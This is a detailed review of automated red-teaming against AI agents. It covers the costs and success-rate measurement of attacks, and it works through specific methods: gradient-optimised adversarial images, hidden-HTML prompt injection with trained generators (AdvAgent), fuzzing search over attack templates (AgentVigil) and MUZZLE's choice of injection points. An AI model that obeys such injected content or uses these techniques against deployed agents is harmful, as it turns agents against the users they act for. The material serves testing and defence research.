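# The cost and adaptability of automated red-teaming for AI agents, and what evolving the meaning of attacks changes

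## How agents are red-teamed and what makes it costly

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, software does most of this work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf. Testers of an agent look for inputs that make it act against its user, for example by sending private files to a stranger. The agent under test is called the target agent, or the "victim" in many papers.

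Security teams have long attacked systems by hand. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out that this is slow, needs skilled people and does not scale to frequent tests. A stored list of attacks costs little to run but goes out of date. In *NAAMSE*, Pai, Shah and Patel (2026) expect that developers have already patched the popular jailbreak prompts of two years ago. Automation can in principle avoid both the manual work and the outdated attacks, but testers still have to pay to run the agent on each attack to learn whether it works.

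### One step of a GUI agent

A GUI agent reads a screen (GUI stands for graphical user interface) and acts by clicking and typing. A computer-use agent also works in the operating system, where it can open files and run programs. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EVA*, write one step of such an agent as

(R, A) = π(I, S)

Here I is the user's instruction, S is a screenshot of the current screen, and π is the agent's model, which takes both and produces written reasoning R and an action A, such as a click at certain coordinates. The software carries out the action, and the next step begins with a new screenshot. Many systems divide a step among several models. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) examines one such system, the open-source Agent S2. A large model plans the action, a small vision model converts the plan into coordinates, and the large model then checks whether the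 action worked.

The instruction and the screenshot enter the same model. The agent should obey the instruction and treat text on the screen only as information, but current models do not reliably distinguish the two. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content the agent will read during its task, such as an email or a web page. In environmental injection, the planted instructions come through the interface itself. Lu and colleagues study false pop-ups by replacing the screenshot S with one that shows a pop-up over the same page. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the attacker's button instead of continuing its task.

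### The red-teaming loop

In each round, a generator, which is a model or other procedure, writes candidate attacks. The test software plants a candidate where the agent will encounter it and starts the agent on an ordinary task. One complete run of the agent on a task is called a rollout. A judge then decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Some judges are simple programs that check where a click landed or whether money left an account, and others are language models that read the record of the rollout. If the attack failed, the generator may use that record to write another version. The search is the procedure that decides which candidates to try, how many to try, and how to use the results.

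*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) is a simple example of this loop for agents that use tools through text. Its generator writes one short injection, the target runs once, and the benchmark's own checker reports success or failure. Later in the search, a language model identifies the likely cause of each failure, such as the agent treating the planted text as data and ignoring it, and the generator tries a new variant of the same kind of attack. The method is black-box, meaning the attacker sees only the target's output. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output.

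### What one success costs

The cost of a successful attack consists of a share of whatever the testers spent beforehand, plus the price of the attempts:

cost per successful attack = F/n + k(g + v + j)

F is the one-off cost of training or discovery, and n is the number of successful attacks it is spread across. k is the number of attempts per success, including attempts on cases where no attack succeeded. Each attempt costs g for writing the attack, v for running the agent and j for judging the outcome.

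Attacks that cost less to prepare can need more attempts to succeed. In an invented example, a fixed text costs nothing to write and works once in 50 attempts, while a generator that costs $600 to train works once in four. The $600 is within the $500 to $1,000 that *AgenticRed* (2026) gives for one automated search for attack methods against chat models.

| | Fixed text | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
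| F, one-off cost | $0 | $600 |
| n, successes that share it | any number | 100 |
| k, attempts per success | 50 | 4 |
| g, writing one attack | $0 | $0.30 |
| j, judging one outcome | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Cost per success against an agent (v = $2) | $102.50 | $15.40 |
| Cost per success against a chatbot (v = $0.01) | $3.00 | $7.44 |

The generator recovers its training cost after seven successes against the agent and after 385 against the chatbot. Both attackers are unchanged between the last two rows, and only the price of running the target differs.

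A cost of $2 for one rollout is realistic. A chatbot answers an attack in a single model call, while an agent needs many, and most agents send the whole history of screenshots and plans with every new request. If each step adds one unit of text and images to the prompt, the model processes t units at step t and T(T + 1)/2 units over a run of T steps. That is 465 units for 30 steps and 45,150 for 300. Abhyankar and colleagues observed this growth on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. Late steps took up to three times as long as early ones, and accumulated cost rose quadratically. GTA1, an agent that requests several plans at every step and then picks one, cost $2.43 per task on average. Runs could last tens of minutes, and changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took 12 minutes. Compressing the history or reusing computation from earlier steps would make the cost grow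 more slowly.

Longer tasks cost far more. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 professional workflows from XLANG Lab and collaborators, agents averaged between 95 and 327 steps per task, and the price per task ranged from about $2.40 with the open model MiniMax M3 to about $76 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the higher price, a hundred attempts on one task would cost about $7,600, not counting the cost of writing the attacks. These prices are for ordinary work, and a red-teaming run can cost less because the tester can stop it once the agent has reacted to the injection. Lu and colleagues test only a single decision on a static copy of a page, which reduces v to one model call. This provides less evidence, since one click does not show what the agent would have done over the rest of the task.

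Rollouts also make up much of F. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that training an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed or fail, takes around 10,000 queries to the target, or more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. The same number of attempts against a desktop agent would cost $24,300 at GTA1's average price.

When the target is cheap to run, writing an attack can cost more than running it. Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with the small open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Their own system used 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt. PIMiner, the system that *Agent Against Agent* introduces, used about 14 seconds, mostly because its attacker writes about 10,000 tokens before each attempt. That much writing makes sense when a rollout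 costs $76, but not when it costs a fraction of a cent.

Against a robust target, k far outweighs the other factors. Damianakis and Psounis ran about 44,500 rollouts on 97 scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5 and broke six, or roughly 7,400 rollouts per success. The benchmark's own fixed template, which they tried first, had already broken four of the six, so the other two took about 22,000 rollouts each.

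### Three kinds of adaptability

People may call a red-teaming method adaptable because it adjusts to refusals, or because its attacks carry over to new tasks or to new models. Adjusting to a refusal means changing the next attempt based on how the agent resisted the last one, which lowers k but usually raises g. Carrying over, or transfer, means that an attack or a general lesson works on a task or agent it wasn't developed for. Transfer raises n because the same investment then yields more successes.

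A method can have one of these properties and lack the others. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, writes all its candidates before the first rollout, so it cannot adjust them. It was trained on a related benchmark and against other target models, but in the tests by Damianakis and Psounis, its first attempt broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B. This is strong evidence of transfer to both new tasks and a new model. It transferred poorly to Haiku 5.5, a tougher model, where it broke only five of the 97 scenarios. AutoPI, by contrast, revises its attacks after failures but starts every scenario afresh and carries nothing over from its successes. The fixed template from AgentDojo neither revises its attacks nor carries anything over. It broke 10.4% of the scenarios it was written for and none of the 41 in IPI Arena, a second benchmark.

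### The families of method

Fixed templates are prewritten attacks that are reused unchanged except for a slot that holds the attacker's goal. Optimised images contain pixel changes that a white-box attacker computes from gradients to steer the agent. Trained generators are language models that have learned from many earlier attempts how to write attacks. Live search tries, scores and revises candidate attacks against the running agent, separately for each case. Semantic evolution repeatedly revises an attack's meaning based on the agent's responses, without changing its pixels or layout. Some semantic evolution systems also keep a rule library of general lessons from earlier attacks, which they use to write new ones.

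The literature usually presents these families as a trade-off between efficiency and adaptability. Lu and colleagues describe fixed templates as computationally efficient but poor at adapting to different agents, while search and trained generators adapt better but need more compute. They present semantic evolution with a rule library as a way to avoid this trade-off, since the compute-intensive search happens once and the rules then produce attacks without further search.

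The trade-off holds for each attempt, but not necessarily for each success. A template with g near zero can still cost the most per success if k is large and rollouts are expensive, as in the invented example. Using more computation on each attempt doesn't guarantee more successes either. Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker about the same total computation on AgentDojo, including training. Climbing the Hill had 41 attempts per scenario and broke 84.1% of the scenarios, while PIMiner had 32 and broke 57.3%. The version of AutoPI that only rewrites the benchmark's template had 601 attempts, needed three quarters of the computation, and broke 68.2%. These results are for text-based tools and a small target. The same budget would cover far fewer rollouts with a GUI agent, which would most hurt the attacker that relies on hundreds of attempts.

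### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted within a stated number of attempts. An ASR means little without that number. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^m. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

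In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison of two methods for getting chatbots to answer forbidden requests. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. They also sent unaltered requests to the chatbot Llama 2 7B, repeating each one 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. If a new attack is scored on its best result out of many attempts, it has to beat this kind of repetition before anyone can credit its design.

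Agents show the same dependence on budget. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan broke through that model's safeguards in 4.7% of cases with one strong attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance in every case, the formula would give 38% at ten and over 99% at a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly because cases differ, and attacks on some almost never succeed. An ASR at one budget therefore cannot be used to infer the ASR at another, even with the formula. ASR also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a GUI without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while in a constrained coding environment none succeeded even after 200 attempts.

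Developers and testers also calculate attack success rates differently. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in browser use with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. That rate is the share of all attacks that succeeded, whereas Gray Swan's 63% is the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded. The tests also differed, so the two numbers do not conflict, but comparing them reveals nothing about the model.

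The success criterion can change the result as much as the budget does. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) distinguishes step-level evaluation, which examines each action, from task-level evaluation, which examines the final state. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of computer-use agents across web pages and an operating system, agents attempted the attacker's task in as many as 92.5% of cases but often lacked the skill to finish it. The attack success rate (ASR) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 42.9%. An attempt requires only that the agent be fooled, whereas completion also requires competence, so a more capable model can complete more attacks without being easier to fool.

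Judges' mistakes also distort the measured attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR from single attempts is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With α at 5%, TPR at 90% and FPR at 5%, the expected ASR is 9.25%, almost double the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge passes 2% of failures and its errors are independent, a search that stops at the first reported success has an 87% chance of stopping at a false one within 100 failed attempts. Programs that check the state of the environment avoid many of these errors, which is a reason to prefer them even where a language model would be easier to set up.

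Against the strongest targets, the attack success rate can reach zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against that model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The cost per success then has no finite value, so a tester can report only the cost of the failed search. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for the same attacker at the same budget.

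## Optimised images: attacks computed from a model's gradients

An optimised image is one whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to steer an agent. It looks ordinary to a person and might be a product photo in a shop or the cover picture of a post. The page carries no visible instruction. The technique comes from research on image classifiers, where small pixel changes can make a model mislabel a picture, and it also works on the models behind GUI agents.

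### Computing the pixel changes

The attacker starts with an image x and looks for a small change δ to its pixels. As before, the agent's model π takes an instruction I and a screenshot S. Let c stand for everything else on the page, so that S(c, x + δ) is the screenshot with the altered image in it. The attacker picks a target action a\*, such as opening a certain web address, and solves

minimise over δ: L(δ) = average over (I, c) of −log π(a\* | I, S(c, x + δ))

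subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here π(a\* | I, S) is the probability that the model outputs the target action. The loss L is zero if the model is certain to output a\* and grows as a\* becomes less likely. The limit ε keeps the change small. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and with ε = 16/255 none of these values may change by more than 16.

Attackers usually solve this by projected gradient descent. They run the model on the screenshot and work backwards through its layers to get the gradient, which shows how L would respond to a small change in each colour value. They then update the image:

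δ ← clip(δ − α∇L(δ), −ε, ε)

The step size α sets how far the values move, and the clip function cuts any value past the limit back to it. The attacker repeats the step, often thousands of times, until the model outputs a\*.

This is why the method needs white-box access. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. An attacker who could only query the model would need about 270,000 queries to estimate the gradient for a single step, changing one value at a time. With the weights, one backward pass computes the whole gradient. An attacker without the weights can compute the image on a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the target.

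### Reaching closed models through open ones

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked web agents whose main model was closed. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, which contains working copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker was an ordinary user who could alter one image of their own, which filled less than 5% of the screenshot.

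Some of these agents use a second, open model, called a captioner, to describe images in words for the main model. Wu and colleagues optimised images to make the captioner output the attacker's text, which it did in 92% of cases. An agent running on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and one running on the older GPT-4V did so in 67%. The main model in this attack still responds to words, and the image is only a hidden way of delivering them. When the attacker could put text on the page directly, the success rate against GPT-4o was higher, at 40%, and the attack needed no gradients.

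For agents without an open captioner, they used four versions of CLIP as stand-ins. CLIP is an open model that represents images and texts as vectors, with matching pairs close together. The attack maximises

Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))]

where Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The text z describes what the attacker wants the agent to see, and z⁻ describes what the picture really shows. Success fell to 19% when the closed model captioned each image itself, and to 10% when it saw the image only as part of the screenshot.

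Part of that drop comes from the size of the image. In a simplified test, the attack worked 55% of the time when the image was half as wide as the screenshot and 29% when it was a sixteenth as wide. Adding text that correctly described the original picture lowered the 29% to 13%.

The strongest results come from an attacker with far more control. In *WebInject*, first released as EnvInjection, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker owns the web page and has the weights of the agent's model. The attacker can alter the pixels of the whole visible page. Each type of monitor converts colours in its own way before the agent takes its screenshot, and gradients cannot pass through this conversion, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it for each monitor and computed the gradients through that network. The attack made five open models output the target action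 in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 6% to 35%, depending on the model, for the best pop-up with fixed text. Earlier image attacks, which ignored the colour conversion, never worked.

Each successful attack here causes a single action on a static page that the attacker knows exactly. An ordinary user who uploads a picture to someone else's site knows much less about the page.

### When the page around the image changes

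In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge matters. They placed optimised images in a desktop background or a social media post, each filling about a seventh of the screen, and attacked an agent running on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. Images tuned to one instruction and one screenshot always worked on that pair. They worked at least 31% of the time with new instructions on the same screenshot, but never on new screenshots. The new desktop screenshots differed only in the position of the icons, and no icon covered the image.

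How these models process images helps explain the failure. A vision model divides the screenshot into small patches and converts each patch into a token, and later layers combine these tokens with each other and with the text. Moving the attack image changes where the patch boundaries cut it, and changing what surrounds it changes which tokens its own are combined with. Some agents, including this one, also receive a written list of the elements on the screen, so moving an icon changes the text as well. Pixel changes tuned to one screenshot can therefore depend on details found only in that screenshot.

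Training on many screenshots fixed much of this. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one image across 12 instructions and 12 screenshots. It worked on unseen combinations in 75% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model's randomness setting, but the image always appeared in the same place.

*Realistic Environmental Injection Attacks on GUI Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes that last condition. Its attacker is a regular user who uploads one picture to a shopping, social media or music site. The attacker knows the site's general layout and has the weights of the agent's model, but doesn't know where the picture will appear, what will surround it, what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far. The picture fills 4.7% to 10% of the screenshot.

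Their method, Chameleon, generates the changing pages that the attacker cannot predict. GPT-4o first turns the live site into an empty template. The researchers then collect more than 5,000 real items per site, such as product pictures, titles and prices. At each training step, a program fills the template with randomly chosen items and puts the attacker's picture among them. Another language model writes a plausible user instruction for the resulting page, and the gradient step uses this page. In the objective above, c now varies across the whole site, so δ has to work on average over many positions and neighbours.

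A second addition deals with the small size of the picture. Zhang and colleagues looked at attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each part of the screenshot when it produces its output. In about 82% of successful attacks the picture received more attention on average than the rest of the screen, compared with 61% of failed ones. They therefore added a term to the loss:

L_total = L + 0.3 × (A_out / A_in)

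A_in is the average attention on the picture and A_out the average attention elsewhere, so minimising the loss also draws attention to the picture.

The researchers tested each image on 1,200 new pages per site, with items and instructions that had not appeared in training. The average success rates over six sites show what each part contributes:

| How the image was trained | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
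|---|---|---|
| No surrounding page (earlier approach) | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| 100 collected screenshots, with the attention term | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Simulated pages, without the attention term | 28.2% | 42.6% |
| Simulated pages, with the attention term | 32.6% | 50.1% |

On two other models, UI-TARS-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the full method raised success from 3.9% to 26.2% and from 4.6% to 16.6%.

The first row is a weak baseline because Aichberger and colleagues had already trained on several screens. The second row is a fairer one, and the full method gains about 16 points over it on both models. Most of the improvement comes from varied pages, while the attention term adds four to seven points.

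The test pages came from the same simulator as the training pages, so the results show that the images work on new content in a known layout, but not how well they would work on the live sites. The researchers did run one complete task on a local copy of a music site, and the agent opened the attacker's page as soon as it saw the image. The reported success rate may understate how often the attacks worked, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent output the exact target address.

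Zhang and colleagues also report that larger pictures work better, but size explains only part of the variation. The picture fills about 8.2% of the screen on two of the sites, yet the attack on OS-Atlas succeeded 26% of the time on one and 44% on the other.

### What an optimised image costs

While optimising, the attacker never runs the agent through a task. Each step needs only a forward and a backward pass of the model on one or a few screenshots, so the price of a rollout, v, matters only in the final test. The main expense is F, the one-off cost of producing the image. The four papers report it unevenly:

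| | Access needed | Optimisation steps per image | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weights of the captioner, or of stand-in models | Not reported | An A6000 or A100 GPU, no run time |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights of the agent's model and control of the page | 2,500 | Not reported |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Weights of the agent's model | 600 to 3,000 for one screenshot, 20,000 to 28,000 for many, 74,000 for three models | Eight A100 GPUs, about 300 hours for all evaluations |
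| Zhang and colleagues | Weights of the agent's model | 5,000 | Eight A100 GPUs, no run time |

None of them gives the time or price for a single image. Aichberger and colleagues report the 300 hours for running their evaluations and give no separate figure for the optimisation. Those hours come to 2,400 GPU-hours, or $4,800 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The step counts are not directly comparable. When Aichberger and colleagues trained on many screenshots, each step processed eight of them, so 20,000 steps meant 160,000 passes through the model.

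The step counts also exclude preparation. To train the network that imitates one monitor, Wang and colleagues collected 16,240 examples and went through them 200 times. Their 712 test pages each needed at least one image, so attacking each model took at least 1.78 million optimisation steps.

In the cost formula, F is high and n, the number of successes that share it, is small. An image from Zhang and colleagues that works 32.6% of the time needs about three attempts per success on new pages of the same site, and it can be reused for those attempts without further work. But each image is specific to one site and one target action. Zhang and colleagues needed 24 images and 120,000 steps to cover four models and six sites with a single action.

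An image optimised for one model is more likely to work on another if the two are closely related. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, and images made for one of these three models sometimes worked on another. In one test, images made for OS-Atlas worked on Qwen2-VL 19% of the time. No images worked in either direction between this family and LLaVA, which has a different architecture and different training data. Transfer can also fail within a family. An image that Aichberger and colleagues optimised for three Llama 3.2 models did not work on a fourth. Wang and colleagues did not test transfer to closed models, because optimising over several stand-in models would have taken more computing power than they had.

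### Why test with images at all

Text is usually the better choice for a tester who wants many successes cheaply. Optimised images are worth the expense because they can pass checks that would stop text. A person reviewing the page sees a normal picture, and a filter for suspicious wording finds nothing. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker can plausibly deny tampering with a picture, which is harder with a written instruction.

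A larger ε makes the changes easier to see. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work generally treats changes of up to 16/255 as stealthy, and they stayed within this limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255, so some of their success may have required visible noise.

Optimised images also test a weakness in the model's visual processing that text attacks do not reach. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted content, but an optimised image may contain no instruction to ignore. When Zhang and colleagues told the agent to disregard injected instructions, the attack's success rate on one site fell only from 60.75% to 60.21%. An image can also supply the whole harmful action. Aichberger and colleagues used images to make an agent output complete programs of 33 and 52 tokens, so the attack did not depend on the agent's ability to plan the attacker's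 task. Limited planning ability often held back the text attacks in RedTeamCUA.

Some defences work against these images. A website could add random noise of at most 8/255 to every upload. This noise cut the attack's success rate on LLaVA from 60.75% to 11.84% on the same site, and brought it close to zero on OS-Atlas, but it also visibly degraded photographs. An attacker who expected the noise could include it in training, so the protection might not last.

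Needing the weights seriously limits outsiders, but a developer testing its own model already has them. It can compute gradients directly on a closed model and look for failures that no outside attacker has yet found a way to reach. The models that these researchers attacked using the models' own weights were all open and had at most 90 billion parameters, so the success rates give little indication of what such a test would find on a current frontier agent.

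## AdvAgent, AgentVigil and MUZZLE: training an attacker or searching live

A tester without the model's weights can't compute its gradients and must learn from how the agent behaves. AdvAgent trains a generator on attack attempts collected in advance, while AgentVigil and MUZZLE search for attacks live.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4V, GPT-4o, o3-mini and most of the other targets in these experiments, so the success rates are out of date. The designs still matter because they differ in what the tester pays for.

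### Collecting attempts for a trained generator

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025) attacks a web agent called SeeAct. At each step, SeeAct describes its next action based on a screenshot, then finds the matching element in the page's HTML code. An action has three parts: an operation such as typing, an argument such as a company's name, and the element that receives it. The attack changes only the argument, so an agent that should buy Microsoft shares buys Nvidia shares instead.

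The attacker can edit the page's HTML, like a dishonest site developer or someone who has tampered with a software library the site uses. The attacker puts the attack text in an attribute that the browser does not display, right after the element the agent is about to use, so the screenshot stays the same. Because the position is fixed, the generator only has to learn the wording.

AdvAgent used 440 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites, with 240 for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4 wrote ten varied attacks for each training task. The researchers inserted each attack into the task's page and labelled it a success if the agent's next action exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. That makes 2,400 labelled attempts for one target model, each requiring one agent step.

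### Two stages of training

The generator is a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the attacks that worked:

L_SFT = − average over h of Σᵢ log p(qᵢ⁺ | h)

Here h is the HTML of a page, qᵢ⁺ is a successful attack on that page, and p(q | h) is the probability that the generator writes the text q when given h. Minimising the loss makes the generator more likely to write the successful attacks.

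This stage uses none of the failures, although they carry information. Xu and colleagues show pairs of attacks that differ by one word, of which one works and the other does not. A model that sees only successes can't tell which words mattered. The second stage therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs:

L_DPO = − average over h of Σᵢⱼ log σ(β[r(qᵢ⁺) − r(qⱼ⁻)])

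where r(q) = log [p(q | h) / p_ref(q | h)]

The text qⱼ⁻ is a failed attack on the same page, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from the end of the first stage. So r(q) measures how much more likely the generator has become to write q since then. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the generator may drift from the frozen copy.

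At the start of this stage, the generator and its copy are identical, so both r values are zero and each pair adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the successful text and halves that of the failed one. The difference between the r values becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the pair adds 0.22 to the loss. The factor that scales the pair's effect on the weights also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the generator still gets wrong.

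With both stages, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of tests against SeeAct running on GPT-4V and 99.8% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The best competing method, in which GPT-4 wrote attacks without learning from the agent's responses, reached 64.3% and 28.0% respectively. The first stage alone reached 69.5% on GPT-4V, so the second stage added 28 percentage points there. It did so without running the target again, because the failed attempts it needed had already been collected.

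For the method to work, attacks on the target must succeed fairly often. If four of the ten attacks on a page work, they form 24 pairs with the six failures. If all ten fail, the page contributes nothing to either stage. With a success rate of 1% per attack, only about 23 of the 240 training pages would have even one success. At the rate that Damianakis and Psounis found for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2,400 attempts would probably contain no successes, which would leave the generator with nothing to imitate.

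These success rates also cover only one action on a saved copy of a page. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because web agents at the time rarely completed whole tasks.

### Redirecting a finished attack

Each attack text contains a placeholder for the argument the attacker wants. To change the goal, a program replaces one name with another, without retraining or calling the generator again. When Xu and colleagues did this with attacks that had already worked, the new versions worked 98.5% of the time on GPT-4V and every time on Gemini.

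This brings the cost of writing an attack close to zero and spreads the training cost over more successes. But the new goal has to be similar to the old one. The replacement can switch a purchase from one company to another, but it can't turn a purchase into a deletion, because the operation and the element stay the same.

Other changes did more damage:

| Change to a successful attack on GPT-4V | Success rate after the change |
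|---|---|
| New argument | 98.5% |
| Different hidden attribute | 97.0% |
| Text placed before the element instead of after it | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as the target | 18.0% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of site. Moving the text cut success to 26% on finance sites but left it at 82% or more on the others. The transfer test used 100 attacks, 25 for each type of site, and 15 of the 18 that worked on Gemini were on medical sites. The generator needed feedback from Gemini to reach 99.8% on that model, so each new target model requires collecting attempts and training again.

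Trained attackers often transfer poorly between models, although Climbing the Hill transferred well to one new model. *Agent Against Agent* describes limited transfer as a general weakness of attackers trained by reinforcement learning. It notes that GPT-Red reduced this weakness by training against many different targets, using about as much compute as fine-tuning a frontier model.

### Searching over attack templates

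*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, a long-established way to test software. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs, keeps those that reveal something new, and alters them again. In AgentVigil, the inputs are attack templates, or seeds, with slots for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal. The researchers drew the first seeds from published work, online sources and their own ideas. These seeds include role-play, imitations of the markers that separate data from instructions, and disguised wording.

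In each round, the program picks a seed and has a small language model change it in one of five ways, chosen at random. The model can shorten the seed, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with a second seed, or write a new one in a similar style. The program then tests the result on a sample of tasks. It receives only the success or failure of each attack, not the agent's reasoning.

One success or failure says little about a seed, so AgentVigil scores each one over many tasks:

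score(s) = (a + C·b) / N

N is the number of tasks tried, a is the number of successful attacks, and b is the number of those successes on tasks that no earlier seed had broken. C is the extra weight given to breaking new tasks. In an invented example with C = 1, a seed that breaks 12 of 36 tasks, all broken by earlier seeds, scores 0.33. A seed that breaks nine of the 36, six of them for the first time, scores 0.42.

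To choose the next seed, AgentVigil uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. It stores the seeds in a tree, with every altered seed below the one it came from, and picks the seed with the highest value of

U(s) = score(s) + c·√(ln(V + 1) / v(s))

Here v(s) is the number of seeds that descend from s, V is the sum of these counts over the whole tree, and a small constant prevents division by zero. The second term is a bonus for seeds that the search has hardly explored, and c scales it. Suppose c = 0.5 and V = 20. A seed with a score of 0.6 and 12 descendants gets U = 0.85, while one with a score of 0.4 and two descendants gets 1.02. The search picks the lower-scoring seed because its potential has been tested less. As a seed gains descendants, its bonus shrinks and its score counts for more.

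Game programs usually work down such a tree level by level, then simulate the rest of the game from the position they reach. AgentVigil compares all the seeds at once and skips the simulation, because testing one new seed takes many runs of the agent.

### What the search added

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil against o3-mini on AgentDojo and against GPT-4o on the adversarial VisualWebArena tasks by Wu and colleagues. The tests on the web tasks used only text attacks.

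| Attack | AgentDojo, o3-mini | Web tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's handcrafted attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting seeds | 63% | 54% |
| After ten rounds of search | 71% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 points gained came from a better starting collection and only eight from the search. On the web tasks, the two contributed about equally. In another AgentDojo test, the search started from the benchmark's own attacks and stopped making progress after about four rounds. Picking seeds at random instead of by the selection rule slowed progress. So the rule helped, but within this budget it couldn't make up for a weak starting collection.

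The search tried only 30 new seeds on AgentDojo, three per round, and 100 on the web tasks, ten per round, but testing them took many rollouts. On AgentDojo it tested each seed on a quarter of the tasks. If that means a quarter of the 142 tasks set aside for the search, the 30 seeds took about 1,065 rollouts. The 100 seeds on the web tasks could have taken up to 9,900. Neither figure includes the runs that scored the starting seeds. In the published version, the first limitation Wang and colleagues list is that the method needs a lot of computation.

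### How far the templates carry over

A finished seed is a template, so a tester can reuse it without further search by filling its slots for a new task. The researchers tried the five best seeds from each search on new tasks and models. They counted a task as broken if any of the five worked, so the success rates allow up to five attempts per task.

| New tasks from | Target | Handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil's five best seeds |
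|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Web tasks | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| Web tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| Web tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| Web tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The seeds carried over well to new tasks. On the models used in the search, their success rate fell only from 71% to 65% and from 60% to 59%. They transferred much less reliably to other models, and in three of the six cases they did worse than the handcrafted attacks they were meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler attacks, so a search guided by OpenAI's models may have moved away from what worked on Claude.

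AgentVigil also tests its attacks against a defence that repeats the user's instruction after every tool call. Seeds found without the defence succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 21% for the handcrafted attacks. Running the whole search again against the defended agent raised success to 74%. A developer who tried only the old seeds would have concluded that the defence stopped most attacks.

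### Choosing where to attack

AdvAgent and AgentVigil are given the location for the attack. On a real site, an attacker could write in a comment, a title, a profile or a message, and the agent may never read some of these. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, February 2026) makes choosing the location part of the search. It uses several language-model agents with different jobs to attack web agents on working copies of websites in a closed test environment.

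MUZZLE first runs the target on an ordinary task and records every request to the target's model and every reply. One agent condenses the record into a list of actions, page elements and addresses. Another agent picks out elements that an attacker could change and scores each between 0 and 1, based on how visible the element was to the target, what access rights the attacker would need, and how much text fits. MUZZLE also gives the target the attacker's goal as if it were a normal task and records the steps that achieve it, so the planted text can describe a route known to work on that site.

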